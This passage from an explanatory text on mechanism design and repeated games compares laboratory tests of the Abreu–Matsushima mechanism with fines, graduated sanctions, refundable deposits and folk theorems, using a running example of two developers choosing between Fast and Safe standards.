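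They can do better still if one can compensate the other. Suppose A chooses Fast throughout and B starts with Safe and then switches to Fast. They lose the first piece, but only A pays the fine, and together they keep 310 instead of 300. If B pays A 25, each ends up with 155.

This also raises the fine needed to deter them, from 100 to 160, because together they keep 360 minus the fine, compared with 200 from Safe. As the number of pieces grows, the fine needed rises towards 200, the flat charge needed to make Safe the only equilibrium in the original game.

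## Laboratory tests of the mechanism

Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that in a coordination game like the running example, players would "abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point", an outcome that players expect one another to aim for because it stands out. Here, that outcome is both players choosing Fast. Glazer and Rosenthal "would hesitate to give long odds" on the mechanism succeeding.

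In their reply, Abreu and Matsushima defended simultaneous play and proposed teaching players the solution. They also argued that conventional decision theory already accepts removing dominated strategies step by step, and that a higher fine would make the mechanism stronger. Their "gut instinct" was that the mechanism would "not fare poorly" in a carefully run experiment.

Neither side had any data, so Sefton and Yavaş set out to collect some. They thought it uncontroversial that a higher fine would reduce the use of Fast, but they wanted to know what happens when the fine stays the same and the number of pieces goes up. In theory, adding pieces strengthens the mechanism, but it also lengthens the chain of reasoning that Glazer and Rosenthal doubted people would follow.

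### More pieces at the same fine

In September 1993, Sefton and Yavaş ran three sessions at Pennsylvania State University with 30 people in each, 90 in total. Players chose red or blue, which correspond to Fast and Safe. Payoffs were 2.4 times those in the running example, so before any fine, two players earned 480 each if both always chose Fast and 240 each if both always chose Safe. The sessions used four, eight and twelve pieces. The fine was always 90, equivalent to 37.5 in the running example.

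At that fine, the mechanism needs at least six pieces to work. Theory therefore predicts that players will choose Safe throughout when there are eight or twelve pieces. With four pieces, the fine is too small to start the elimination, so any list is an equilibrium if both players submit it.

Sefton and Yavaş thought that 100 pieces, the number in the original debate, would be unmanageable in a laboratory. They also kept the fine low enough that Fast was still the better choice in a game not cut into pieces, because with a higher fine people might have chosen Safe for reasons unrelated to the pieces.

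Participants played one practice round and fourteen paid rounds, facing a new anonymous opponent each time. This let them learn while keeping each round close to a one-off game. A hundred points were worth 25 cents, and participants earned $12.60 on average.

The results were nearly the opposite of the prediction. With eight and twelve pieces, only about one list in thirty was Safe throughout in the last seven rounds. All-Safe lists became more common with four pieces, and 29 of the 30 players submitted one in the final round.

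In each session, at least 95% of lists still included Safe somewhere. A typical list began with Safe and switched once to Fast, and by the last seven rounds fewer than 3% of lists switched back from Fast to Safe.

Participants usually switched after three or four Safe choices, regardless of the number of pieces. In the final round, differences in this number between sessions were not statistically significant. The share of Safe choices therefore fell as the number of pieces rose, from almost all of a four-piece list to roughly a third of a twelve-piece list.

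Glazer and Rosenthal were right that people would not follow the argument to its end. But the mechanism, or at least the fine, had an effect, since 22 of 24 players chose Fast in the small trial without a fine. Sefton and Yavaş could not tell how much of the effect came from dividing the game into pieces. Nearly everyone made some Safe choices even with four pieces, when the theory gives no reason to expect them.

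Stopping early also paid better than the predicted outcome. Two players who both switched after four pieces kept 270 each with eight pieces and 310 each with twelve, after paying the fine. Playing safe throughout would have earned them 240.

### A target that pays more

In March 1994, Sefton and Yavaş ran a second experiment with another 90 people. They used a game in which the target paid both players more but was the riskier choice. Neither side of the original debate had doubted that the mechanism would work in such a game.

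The sessions again used four, eight and twelve pieces, this time with a fine of 160. For the mechanism to work, the fine F had to satisfy F > 960/T, where T is the number of pieces. Sefton and Yavaş state that six pieces are enough, but 960/6 is exactly 160, so the minimum is seven. The error does not affect their results, because no session used six pieces.

The table shows how often people chose the target in every piece.

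| Pieces | Does theory single out the target? | Target pays less (1993) | Target pays more (1994) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 29 of 30 lists in the final round | 43% of lists over all paid rounds |
| 8 | Yes | About 1 list in 30 in the last seven rounds | 11 of 30 lists in the first round, none in the final round |
| 12 | Yes | About 1 list in 30 in the last seven rounds | 38% of lists over all paid rounds |

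Four pieces again produced the most complete success, which the theory does not predict. The second experiment's other results were more favorable to Abreu and Matsushima. Going from eight pieces to twelve at the same fine increased both the number of target choices and their share of the list, as they would have expected. The results also suggest that the mechanism is better at helping people reach an outcome they would all like than at holding them to one they would rather leave, such as Safe in the running example.

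### Simultaneous lists or alternating moves

The sequential version, in which players move in turn, was supposed to be easier to understand. Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, gave a theoretical reason. They showed that solving a game by iterated dominance involves the same comparisons as solving some sequential game by backward induction. In the sequential game, players can start from the last move, whereas a list of possible strategies doesn't show them which comparison to make first.

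Katok and colleagues compared the two versions in 2000, using the payoffs of the running example, ten pieces or stages, and a fine of 50. They ran five sessions of each version with 174 business students in total. Players had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing three practice rounds and fourteen paid rounds. Each point was worth one cent, and players changed opponents after every round.

In the first paid round, both players chose Safe throughout in none of the 43 simultaneous games and 3 of the 44 sequential ones. By the last round, this had risen to 30% of simultaneous games and 18% of sequential ones. Over all the paid rounds, the shares were 15% and 10%.

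At least one player paid the fine in 85% of the simultaneous games and 90% of the sequential ones, although in theory nobody ever pays it. Fines were this common because, under both sets of rules, any use of Fast leads to a fine for someone.

Players understood the first step. In the simultaneous version, 95% of lists began with Safe. In the sequential version, the second mover ended with Safe 98% of the time, consistent with backward induction. The sequential games tended to begin with Fast and end with Safe, so players seem to have reasoned back a few stages from the end but not all the way to the beginning.

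The sequential version did no better than the simultaneous one. Averaged across sessions, Safe made up about 75% of choices in the last seven rounds of the simultaneous version and 58% in the sequential one. Only this difference came close to statistical significance (p = 0.08).

Results also varied widely between groups playing under identical rules. In the last seven rounds, one simultaneous session produced the predicted outcome in 59% of games, and two others never produced it. People in a session kept meeting one another, so their choices were not independent, and each version effectively provides only five observations.

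### Limited depth of reasoning

The most common explanation for these results is that people reason only a few steps ahead. When the fine is large enough, the best reply is to switch one piece after the rival, so each further step of reasoning adds one Safe choice. Someone who stops after three or four steps submits three or four Safe choices, which is what Sefton and Yavaş observed.

Other experiments have produced similar results. Katok and colleagues cite work by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, who found that most people make the equilibrium choice when it takes one or two rounds of iterated dominance to find, but far fewer do when it takes three. Alon and colleagues found a similar drop in data from Fudenberg and Liang (2019), who had online workers play 200 games with three options per player and random payoffs. Three or four steps is quite good by comparison. The similarity of the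 mechanism's steps may help, since a player who has understood one can repeat it.

But a fixed limit on reasoning does not explain all the results. Sefton and Yavaş describe people in all three sessions of their first experiment as carrying the argument through about four steps. With four pieces, no list was dominated, so there was no such argument to follow. In their second experiment, people chose the target more often with twelve pieces than with eight, although a fixed limit would have produced about the same number in both.

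The learning in 2000 is also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. Players who submitted lists with a single switch began with three or four Safe choices on average, as in 1993, but by the last round most of their choices were Safe. Katok and colleagues suggest that people moved towards whatever would have done better against their past opponents. After meeting several rivals who switched after four pieces, a player might wait for five next time. If enough people do this, a group can come close to choosing Safe throughout without anyone thinking ten steps ahead.

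In 1993 that process stalled. With twelve pieces, the switch tended to come later in the second half of the session than in the first, but it showed little sign of changing within the last seven rounds. Between the final two rounds, most people kept the same list, and those who changed it were about as likely to move the switch earlier as later.

### Switching too early or too late

Another possible explanation lies in the payoffs, because a player can switch too early or too late. A player who switches one piece too late loses what matching the rival's Fast would have earned in that piece. A player who switches one piece too early, at the same time as the rival, earns that amount but pays the fine. Since players do not know when their next opponent will switch, it matters which mistake costs more.

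The table works this out for the five designs in which theory predicts the target throughout and players submitted their lists simultaneously.

| Experiment | Pieces | Cost of switching one piece too late | Cost of switching one piece too early | What happened over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, target pays more | 8 | 120 | 40 | Lists with the target throughout disappeared |
| 1993 | 8 | 60 | 30 | Little change |
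| 1994, target pays more | 12 | 80 | 80 | Lists with the target throughout stayed at about 38% |
| 1993 | 12 | 40 | 50 | Safe choices increased, then levelled off |
| 2000 | 10 | 20 | 30 | Safe choices kept increasing |

Safe choices increased when switching too early led to larger losses than waiting too long. When the reverse was true, people had reason to switch early, and the target did not become more common.

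Suppose, for example, that opponents are equally likely to switch after two, three, four, five or six Safe choices. In the 1993 game with eight pieces, a player's best reply is then to switch after four, which is the average, so the group has no reason to change its average even if everyone reasons perfectly. With twelve pieces the best reply is five, but it earns only 2 points more than four, worth half a cent. In 2000 the best reply was also five, and the extra 2 points were worth two cents.

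This reading comes from comparing results after the experiments were run, and the designs differ in other ways too. The fine in 2000 was a third larger relative to the payoffs than in 1993. The fine of 50 was just large enough to make Safe as good a bet as Fast in an uncut game, a condition Sefton and Yavaş had deliberately avoided. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the larger fine alone.

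If the explanation is right, a fine just above the theoretical minimum is too low. In the running example, with a fine of F, switching one piece too late costs 200/T and switching one piece too early costs F − 200/T. Switching too early costs more than switching too late only if the fine is above 400/T, twice the minimum. With 100 pieces, that is still only 4.

The larger problem with 100 pieces may be how long they take. In 2000, players added three or four Safe choices to their lists over fourteen paid rounds. At that pace, they would need more than 300 rounds to get through a list of 100.

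### Fixed partners, explanations and higher fines

Sefton and Yavaş suggested that the mechanism might work better if people kept the same opponent. Each could then see when the other switched and respond in the next round, so the unravelling that players are meant to work out in their heads might instead happen over time. Clark and Sefton (2001) tried this in a stag hunt, with the better-paying outcome as the target. According to Katok and colleagues, the mechanism was more successful there than when opponents changed every round.

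That result may not carry over to the running example, where trust between the players favours Fast rather than the target. With ten pieces and a fine of 50, a developer could still gain 30 by waiting one piece longer than the other developer, but might then lose 50 in every later round if the other went back to Safe. Katok and colleagues changed the pairings partly for this reason. With fixed partners, opening with Fast is a dominated choice only in the last round.

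Neither team tested Abreu and Matsushima's suggestion of explaining the solution to the players. Sefton and Yavaş worried that players would take an explanation as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. An explanation would be easier to write for a stag hunt, because the experimenter could truthfully say that the fine will help both players earn as much as possible without having to pay it. A regulator could not say that to developers who would earn more from Fast.

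Sefton and Yavaş's remaining suggestion was to raise the fine until people behaved as predicted, and to treat the gap between that fine and the theoretical minimum as a measure of "psychological barriers". They warned that the fine needed might be large enough to outweigh every other incentive, and that a fine that worked for one number of pieces might not work for a larger number.

There seems to have been little further laboratory work on the question. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, cites one laboratory test of mechanisms played in stages. Its list of the main unsolved problems includes a systematic theory of implementation for players who are not fully rational.

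Some theorists have instead designed mechanisms for players who learn from experience. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, assume that players use regret matching, a simple rule that moves them towards choices that would have served them better in the past. Over time, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which are patterns of play, possibly guided by a shared signal, in which nobody gains by departing from their part. Banerjee, Chen and Sun construct a mechanism in which every correlated equilibrium gives the designer's chosen outcome. In simulations, buyers and sellers using regret matching converged on that outcome.

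The simulation provides no direct evidence of how people would behave. This mechanism also relies on more than small fines, since some of its penalties must exceed the most that any player could gain from a change in the outcome.

However, the same learning argument applies to the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism. No correlated equilibrium uses a strategy that iterated strict dominance removes, so the only correlated equilibrium in the ten-piece example is for both developers to play Safe throughout. Two developers who followed regret matching would therefore eventually play Safe throughout, without working through the ten steps in advance. The theory does not guarantee that they would do so within fourteen rounds or any other fixed number.

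## When penalties charged at every stage add up

The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism fines each developer at most once, however often it chooses Fast. A regulator could instead charge for every violation, or keep charging for an old one, so that small penalties add up. Suppose the two developers choose a standard ten times in a row, and each sees the other's choice before choosing again. Payoffs at each stage are a tenth of those in the running example: 20 each if both choose Fast, 10 each if both choose Safe, and nothing if they choose differently.

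### A flat fine at every stage

Suppose the regulator charges f each time a developer chooses Fast. The three thresholds for this charge are each a tenth of those for a charge on a single choice, and they apply at every stage. When f is above 5, Safe becomes risk-dominant. Above 10, Safe gives both developers a higher payoff than Fast, and above 20, it is the better choice whatever the rival does.

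Only a fine above 20 per stage guarantees that both developers choose Safe. With a fine of 12, both would do better if they both chose Safe, but a developer that expects its rival to choose Fast still earns 8 by choosing Fast and nothing by choosing Safe. They could both choose Fast for all ten stages, pay 120 each in fines and finish with 80 each, when they would have earned 100 each if both had chosen Safe.

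Charging a penalty at every stage does not lower the total. Ten fines of 20 come to 200, the same as when the regulator charged for every piece of a single game. Endres and Rundshagen (2016), in *Optimal Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, reach a similar result for offenders who never know which period will be their last. Under a uniform penalty, a person offends either in every period or in none, depending on whether the gain exceeds the expected penalty. If the regulator detects only half of all uses of Fast, the fine therefore has to be above 40.

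A flat fine at each stage still has some practical advantages over a single large one. The regulator never has to collect 200 at once, and it can see after one stage whether the fine is too low.

The fine can be smaller in a prisoner's dilemma than in the deadlock game. With the earlier payoffs divided by ten, each violation in the prisoner's dilemma gains a developer 10 whatever the rival does, so a fine just above 10 is enough. In the deadlock game each violation gains 20, so the fine has to be above 20.

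### A penalty that outlasts the violation

Small charges can do more if the gain comes once and the charge keeps coming. Suppose a violation earns a developer a one-off gain g, and the regulator then charges it f at every later stage, whatever it does. If the discount factor is δ, the charges are worth

δf + δ²f + δ³f + … = δf/(1 − δ)

at the time of the violation. They match or outweigh the gain if δ is at least g/(g + f). With a gain of 10 and a charge of 1, the discount factor has to be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. A charge of 5 would deter even a developer with a discount factor of two thirds, while a charge of 0.1 would need one of about 0.99.

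This calculation assumes that the developer can gain only once. If it can violate again, the charge of 1 no longer deters it, because it pays that charge whether or not it does. With a discount factor of 10/11, a gain of 10 at every stage is worth 110, while the charges are worth 10. The regulator can fix this by adding another charge of 1 per stage for each new violation. Each violation then carries its own permanent penalty, so the same condition applies to each. A developer that had violated five times would be paying 5 per stage.

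The scheme does little in the coordination game. A developer has no reason to be the only one to leave Safe, and if each expects the other to play Fast, a developer who plays Safe loses 20 immediately to avoid a charge worth 10.

The deterrent also weakens as the end of the game approaches. Suppose nobody discounts future payoffs and the charges stop when the game ends. With a charge of 1 per stage, a violation that gains 10 is worthwhile whenever fewer than ten stages remain after it, so the charge never deters it in a ten-stage game. In a longer game with a discount factor of 0.95, the charge fails to deter it in the last fifteen stages. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep collecting charges after the game ends.

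### Fines that rise with each violation

A regulator could also start with a small fine and raise it each time. Suppose each violation earns the developer 10, and the fine is 2 for the first violation, 4 for the second, and 2k for the k-th. The developer nets 8, 6, 4 and 2 from the first four violations and would only break even on the fifth, so it stops after four with a total profit of 20. A flat fine of just over 10 would have prevented all four violations.

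Endres and Rundshagen show that under rising fines an offender continues for as long as the gain exceeds the next expected fine. Weak detection therefore allows more violations before the offender stops. If the regulator catches only half of the violations, the expected fine for the next one is 1 for a developer with a clean record and rises by 1 each time the developer is fined. The developer continues until the regulator has caught it nine times, which takes eighteen violations on average and earns it a profit of 90.

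In the coordination game, the same fines first exceed 5 at the third violation, 10 at the sixth and 20 at the eleventh, so they never become high enough to rule out Fast within ten stages. Two developers who choose Fast throughout would each pay 110 in fines and keep 90.

Rising fines are a simple form of graduated sanctions, an idea from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) used large studies of forests and of irrigation systems in Nepal to dispute the assumption that governments always look after such resources better than their users do. Graduated sanctions are the fifth of eight principles she identified in durable institutions. Under this principle, the punishment depends on the violation's seriousness and context.

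*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) turns the principle into a small model. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in years of jail, where defecting always saves a player one year. Each player has a counter k that records past defections, and defecting adds λk years to the sentence. Once λk is above 1, defection is strictly dominated. If λ is 0.2 and the counter starts at zero, the first defection carries no penalty and each of the next four adds less than a year. The player defects five times and saves three years in total before the penalty cancels the gain from defecting.

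Harré expects forward-looking agents, especially AI systems, to avoid building up a record even when the first penalties are light, but this does not follow if every violation gains the same amount. With fines of 2, 4, 6 and so on, a developer that plans all ten stages in advance still does best with four violations, because nothing it could do later would make those four unprofitable. Foresight matters more when the gains vary, because a developer might then save the violations with the lowest fines for the stages in which Fast gains it the most.

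### Mistakes and the case for a low first fine

The main argument for graduated sanctions is that both people and those who monitor them make mistakes. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of models of shared resources, contrasts graduated sanctions with "grim trigger", a strategy that abandons cooperation for good after a single violation. A low first penalty works as a warning and lets the offender correct an error before cooperation collapses. If the regulator in the examples above wrongly accuses a developer once, the developer loses 2 under rising fines. Under the lasting charge, it loses 10 if its discount factor is 10/11.

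Harré suggests letting the counter fall over time so that occasional lapses do not count against a player for ever, but developers could exploit this. Suppose the counter falls by one after each stage on Safe. A developer that alternates between Fast and Safe then pays only 2 for each violation and makes a profit of 40 over ten stages, twice what it would make if the counter never fell.

Economists have found it hard to justify penalties that rise with each repeat offence. Miceli (2012) reviewed the literature in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* and found that standard models generally favour penalties that stay flat or fall. If the first fine is high enough to deter, there are no repeat offenders for a higher fine to deter. Rising penalties make more sense if some first offences are accidents, or if the authorities do not know how much each offender stands to gain.

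Miceli's model has two periods, and some offenders will offend whatever the penalty. Since punishing them is costly, it can be cheaper to let first offences go and punish only repeat offences. But this also lets everyone else offend once without punishment. The policy is worthwhile only if the harm from those extra offences is smaller than the saving on punishment.

Suppose penalties can deter 80% of developers, each violation earns the developer 10 and does 100 of harm to the public, and each unit of fine costs the regulator 1 to impose. Ignoring first violations causes an extra 80 of harm per developer on average and saves only 2 in punishment costs. The regulator would do much better to charge 20 for the first violation and nothing for the second. The first fine has to be 20 because a developer that pays it can violate again without a fine, gaining 20 in total from the two violations.

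Emons, in *Subgame Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, reached a more extreme result for offenders with limited wealth who may offend twice. The best scheme takes everything they own for the first offence and nothing for the second. In *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, Emons (2007) assumed that law-abiding people may also offend by accident. Falling penalties are then best if the gain from offending is small, and rising penalties are best if it is large. Rising penalties make honesty more attractive in that model because an honest person who has one accident pays less.

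Some experimental evidence supports high first fines. In *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model*, Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues found that falling fines reduced risky behaviour more than rising ones did.

The cheapest penalty scheme also depends on the length of the game. Falling penalties can be cheapest in Endres and Rundshagen's two-period model, but in their open-ended model the cheapest scheme always has rising penalties. The rise is abrupt. Offenders pay nothing until they reach a certain number of convictions, and after at most one intermediate fine they pay the maximum. With a stricter limit on crime, the maximum applies sooner. The scheme is designed to hold crime to a chosen level as cheaply as possible, so it tolerates some early offences. This makes it a poor fit for a standard under which a single violation could do great harm.

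Evidence from AI systems is lacking so far. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules, including graduated sanctions based on Ostrom's work, for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. In simulations of 500 rounds, no agent triggered a sanction, partly because a separate reputation system had already reduced the influence of agents that misbehaved.

### Refundable deposits

A lasting charge fails near the end of a game because the regulator collects it after the violation. In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) instead have the players pay in advance and get their money back if they behave.

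In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, if both players know which stage is the last, neither has anything to lose by choosing Fast in that stage. Backward induction then leads them to choose Fast in every earlier stage too.

In the deposit scheme, the players first make their choices, see what everyone did and receive their earnings. Each then decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary, who announced the amounts and the refund rule before the game began. The intermediary returns the deposits without interest after the last stage.

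The first player to depart from the plan gets nothing back, but the others can still recover their deposits. Missing a deposit counts as a departure, as does choosing Fast. After a departure, deposits stop and the players switch permanently to the one-stage equilibrium that is worst for the player who departed. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both choose Fast.

In this example, two developers play the prisoner's dilemma over three stages with a discount factor of 0.9. In each stage, they earn 20 each if both choose Safe and 10 each if both choose Fast, while a developer that chooses Fast alone earns 30. Each developer deposits 2 after the first stage and 8 after the second. The table shows what a developer can expect from each stage onward if its rival keeps to the plan for as long as the developer does.

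| Stage | Deposit already paid | Keep to the plan | Switch to Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 53.1 | 47.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 39 | 39 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

In the last stage, Safe earns 20 plus a refund of 10, while Fast earns 30 and loses the refund, so both yield 30. In the second stage, a developer that keeps to the plan earns 20, pays 8 and expects 30 at the next stage, worth 27 after discounting, for a total of 39. Switching to Fast earns 30 immediately and then 10, worth 9 after discounting, once both developers are on Fast, which also totals 39. Slightly larger deposits would break both ties in favour of Safe.

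A developer that keeps to the plan loses little. Three stages on Safe would be worth 54.2 without deposits, and waiting for the refund reduces that by 1.1. Without the scheme, both developers would choose Fast throughout and earn only 27.1.

Two stages are not enough at these payoffs, because a developer that switches in the first stage gains 10, loses only 9 from the rival's response, and has not yet paid a deposit it could lose. If both earned 21 on Safe instead of 20, a single deposit of 9 would make a two-stage game work. Salizzoni and colleagues calculated the shortest workable game for a wide range of payoffs and discount factors. For most of the well-known prisoner's dilemmas they took from earlier research, two or three stages were enough.

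The deposits must add up to at least the gain from choosing Fast in the last stage, which is 10 here. This minimum does not depend on the length of the game or the discount factor. Developers must also deposit the money before the last choice, because a developer that has just chosen Fast can refuse to pay more.

### How small deposits build a large stake

A developer that can afford to pay only 1 per stage can build up a stake of 10 over the ten stages before the last one. The stake grows with every payment, while the total cost of the payments in present value has a limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, paying 1 at every stage costs no more than 10 in present value, even if the payments never end. In a fifty-stage game, the developer has 49 at stake when it makes its last choice.

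At the start of that game, a refund of 50 so far in the future is worth only about 0.3, so it does little to deter an early violation. But the developers would also lose many stages of higher earnings by returning to Fast early. At these payoffs, the deposits are needed to deter violations only in the last two stages.

The cheapest schedule therefore collects the money as late as possible, so that the players get it back soon after paying. In a fifty-stage game, two deposits of 2 and 8 just before the end would have the same effect as in the three-stage game. Salizzoni and colleagues note that earlier deposit schemes usually required the full amount at the outset, which is the most expensive arrangement for players who discount the future. However, larger and earlier deposits leave a margin for error in estimating what the players stand to gain.

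Their main theorem covers games with any finite number of players and choices. The designer picks a pattern of play that would hold in an infinitely repeated game if the players responded to any departure with the worst one-stage equilibrium for whoever departed. At every stage, a player's loss from that response must exceed its gain from departing by at least some fixed margin. The theorem states that deposits can then support the pattern as a subgame-perfect equilibrium in every finite game above a certain length.

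For the prisoner's dilemma, this condition is the same as the one for a lasting penalty. A player who violates the standard gains 10 once, then loses 10 at every later stage because play returns to Fast, so the discount factor must be above 10/(10 + 10), or one half. If players are patient enough, deposits can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their worst one-stage equilibrium does.

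The deadlock game fails that test. Its only one-stage equilibrium gives each developer 20, while they would each get 10 if both played Safe. Voluntary deposits cannot make up the difference because a developer never gets back more than it paid in. A regulator could make deposits compulsory, but in a ten-stage game without discounting it would have to take more than 110 from each developer before the game began. A developer earns 100 over the ten stages if both stay on Safe, while one that switches in the first stage earns 30 and then 20 in each of the other nine, or 210 in total.

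The theorem also doesn't rule out other equilibria. If two developers expect each other to choose Fast, both can do so throughout and pay no deposits. This is an equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game. In the coordination game, Safe can already hold without deposits, and the regulator's difficulty is getting rid of Fast.

The scheme needs an intermediary who can observe everyone's choices and will stick to the refund rule. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that this shifts the need for commitment from the players to the intermediary. They assume that everyone observes the choices accurately, and they leave unreliable monitoring and experiments with real players to future work.

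*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) tested a simpler kind of deposit in the laboratory. Participants paid a refundable deposit when they joined agreements modelled on international treaties. These agreements could increase contributions to a shared good without a strong regulator. Even deposits too small to deter violations helped, apparently by making it easier for members to coordinate. That is encouraging for games where everyone gains from cooperating, but in the running example better coordination could just as easily lead both developers to Fast.

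### Costs, collection and the last stage

The table compares the four schemes in the ten-stage prisoner's dilemma, where each violation gains the violator 10. It includes discounting only in the cost of waiting for a deposit.

| Scheme | Penalty | Cost to a developer that stays on Safe | Who holds the money | Effect near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fine | Just over 10 per violation, or just over 100 for ten | None | The developer, until it violates | As strong in the last stage as in the first |
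| Lasting charge | 1 at every later stage for each violation | None | The developer, possibly long after the violation | Too weak unless charges continue after the game |
| Rising fines | 2, then 4, 6 and so on | None | The developer, while the regulator keeps a record | A developer with a clean record can profit from four late violations |
| Refundable deposits | Loss of a stake of at least 10 by the last stage | The wait for the refund | A neutral intermediary | Strongest in the last stage |

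Each of these schemes needs a penalty worth at least 10 to deter a gain of 10. The lasting charge spreads that amount over later stages, and deposits can spread it over earlier ones. The deposit scheme appears to need only a single stake of 10, where flat fines might total 100, but it also relies on the rival's return to Fast, which lowers a violator's payoff by 10 at every remaining stage. The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism can use a much smaller fine because it applies to a game in which no player gains by being the only one to leave Safe.

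The schemes also place different demands on the regulator. It can collect a lasting charge only if the developer stays in business and within reach for years. Rising fines require a reliable record, since a developer that could start again under a new name would only ever pay 2. A flat fine requires less of the regulator, but the developer must still be able to pay after the last stage, when it may have little reason to cooperate. McEvoy, in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, describes a similar problem for treaties between sovereign states, where no strong outside body can punish violators, yet a penalty must be large enough to deter violations and credible enough that states expect to pay it. A deposit makes collection easier because the intermediary already has the money.

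## Repeated play with observed history

The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism requires each developer to submit all ten choices at once, but competitors usually see what a rival has done before they choose again. Suppose instead that the ten pieces of the coordination game are played as ten stages. In each stage, the developers choose simultaneously and then see the result. Each developer again earns 20 if both choose Fast, 10 if both choose Safe, and nothing if their choices differ. Whoever chooses Fast first still pays the single fine of 50.

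A can now open with Fast. If B opens with Safe, neither earns anything in the first stage and A pays a fine of 50. Neither player can be fined after that, so the other nine stages are an ordinary coordination game. If B then joins A in playing Fast, each earns 180 over those stages, which leaves A with 130 after the fine. Both do better than the 100 they would each have earned by playing Safe throughout.

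The same move undermined the mechanism when the developers took turns and A always went first. Here B has to guess whether A will choose Fast again in the second stage, which is easy because A has just given up 10 in earnings and paid 50. If A then returned to Safe, A would finish with only 40, so the opening makes sense only if A intends to choose Fast again. Game theorists call this inference forward induction.

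It is still an equilibrium for both developers to choose Safe in every stage, whatever has happened, because neither gains by switching. But it is no longer the only one. A leading and B following is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium if both would otherwise stay on Safe. Both can even open with Fast, each losing 50 and keeping 150, if a developer who holds back in the first stage can expect both to choose Safe from then on. Holding back would then earn only 90. With hidden lists, this plan was not an equilibrium because the rest of the rival's list was fixed, so a developer gained 30 by waiting one piece.

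A developer who leads in the first stage keeps 180 minus the fine, so the fine must exceed 80 to deter this. With T stages the threshold is 100 − 200/T, or 98 for a hundred stages, because the leader gives up only one stage's earnings. Dividing the game into more stages lowered the fine needed when the lists were hidden, but raises it when the developers can watch each other. Even with a fine of 90, both developers could open with Fast and keep 110 each. If the punishment for holding back is a return to Safe, that plan remains stable until the fine exceeds 110.

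Glazer and Perry's remedy of fining the last developer to choose Fast also works when developers choose simultaneously within a stage, again with any fine above 20. It requires a last stage that everyone knows in advance and a regulator who can still collect the fine afterward.

### The same fine in the other two games

Observation has the opposite effect in the prisoner's dilemma. With hidden lists, a single fine of 50 could not deter a developer from choosing Fast in every stage against a rival who chose Safe. A rival who can see the developer choosing Fast will stop choosing Safe after the first stage.

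In the ten-stage version, backward induction implies that once someone has triggered the fine, both developers choose Fast for the rest of the game and earn 10 each per stage. A developer who leaves Safe in the first stage therefore earns 120 in total, 30 in that stage and 90 over the other nine, and pays the fine, compared with 200 for staying. The gain from leaving Safe is largest in the last stage, when there are no later earnings to lose, and it is 10 before the fine.

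A fine just above 10 is therefore enough. It also makes Safe better against a rival who is about to choose Fast, because matching that rival would earn 10 but incur a slightly larger fine. Choosing Safe at every stage is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. With a hundred stages, the fine could be just over 1.

In the deadlock game, the fine, like a compulsory deposit, has to exceed 110 because leaving Safe in the first stage earns 110 more than staying on it.

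| Game | Fine needed with ten hidden pieces | Fine needed with ten observed stages | With more observed stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | Above 20 | Above 80 to stop one developer leading the other to Fast | Rises towards 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | At least 100 | Above 10 | Falls towards zero |
| Deadlock game | At least 200 | Above 110 | Falls towards 100 |

A single fine applies only to the first departure from Safe, so how well it deters that departure depends on what the developers expect to happen afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma they expect an outcome that both dislike, while in the other two games they can expect one that both prefer to Safe.

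### Trigger strategies and the folk theorem

In a trigger strategy, such as grim trigger, players follow an agreed pattern until someone deviates, then switch to one that is worse for the deviator. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of playing Fast forever can sustain Safe without any fine if the discount factor is at least one half.

Folk theorems describe everything that threats of this kind can support. They start from each player's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. No equilibrium can give a player less on average, because the player could ignore any agreement and take the minmax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, gave the best-known version for players who discount the future. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The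 Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, restate a generalised form of it. If two players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endless game can come as close as desired to any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player at least the minmax payoff.

Patient players can therefore sustain an outcome even when another would be better for all of them, but only if it gives each player more than they can guarantee themselves. In the ten-stage coordination game, a developer can guarantee an average of about 6.7 per stage by randomly choosing Safe with probability two-thirds, which is less than the 10 each gets when both choose Safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, always choosing Fast guarantees 10, and both choosing Safe gives each developer 20. In the deadlock game, always choosing Fast guarantees 20 and both choosing Safe gives each developer only 10, so no amount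 of patience will sustain Safe.

The theorem is also of limited help to a regulator. It shows that Safe can be an equilibrium outcome in two of the games, but also that Fast and many mixtures of the two can be. The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism was attractive because it left only one equilibrium, whereas repetition adds more.

### When everyone knows the last stage

These threats fail in the prisoner's dilemma when the players know which stage is the last, but they can still work in some other games. Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that under weak conditions a long finitely repeated game can sustain nearly every outcome that an infinitely repeated one can. The main condition, as they restated it in 1996, is that each player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the single-stage game.

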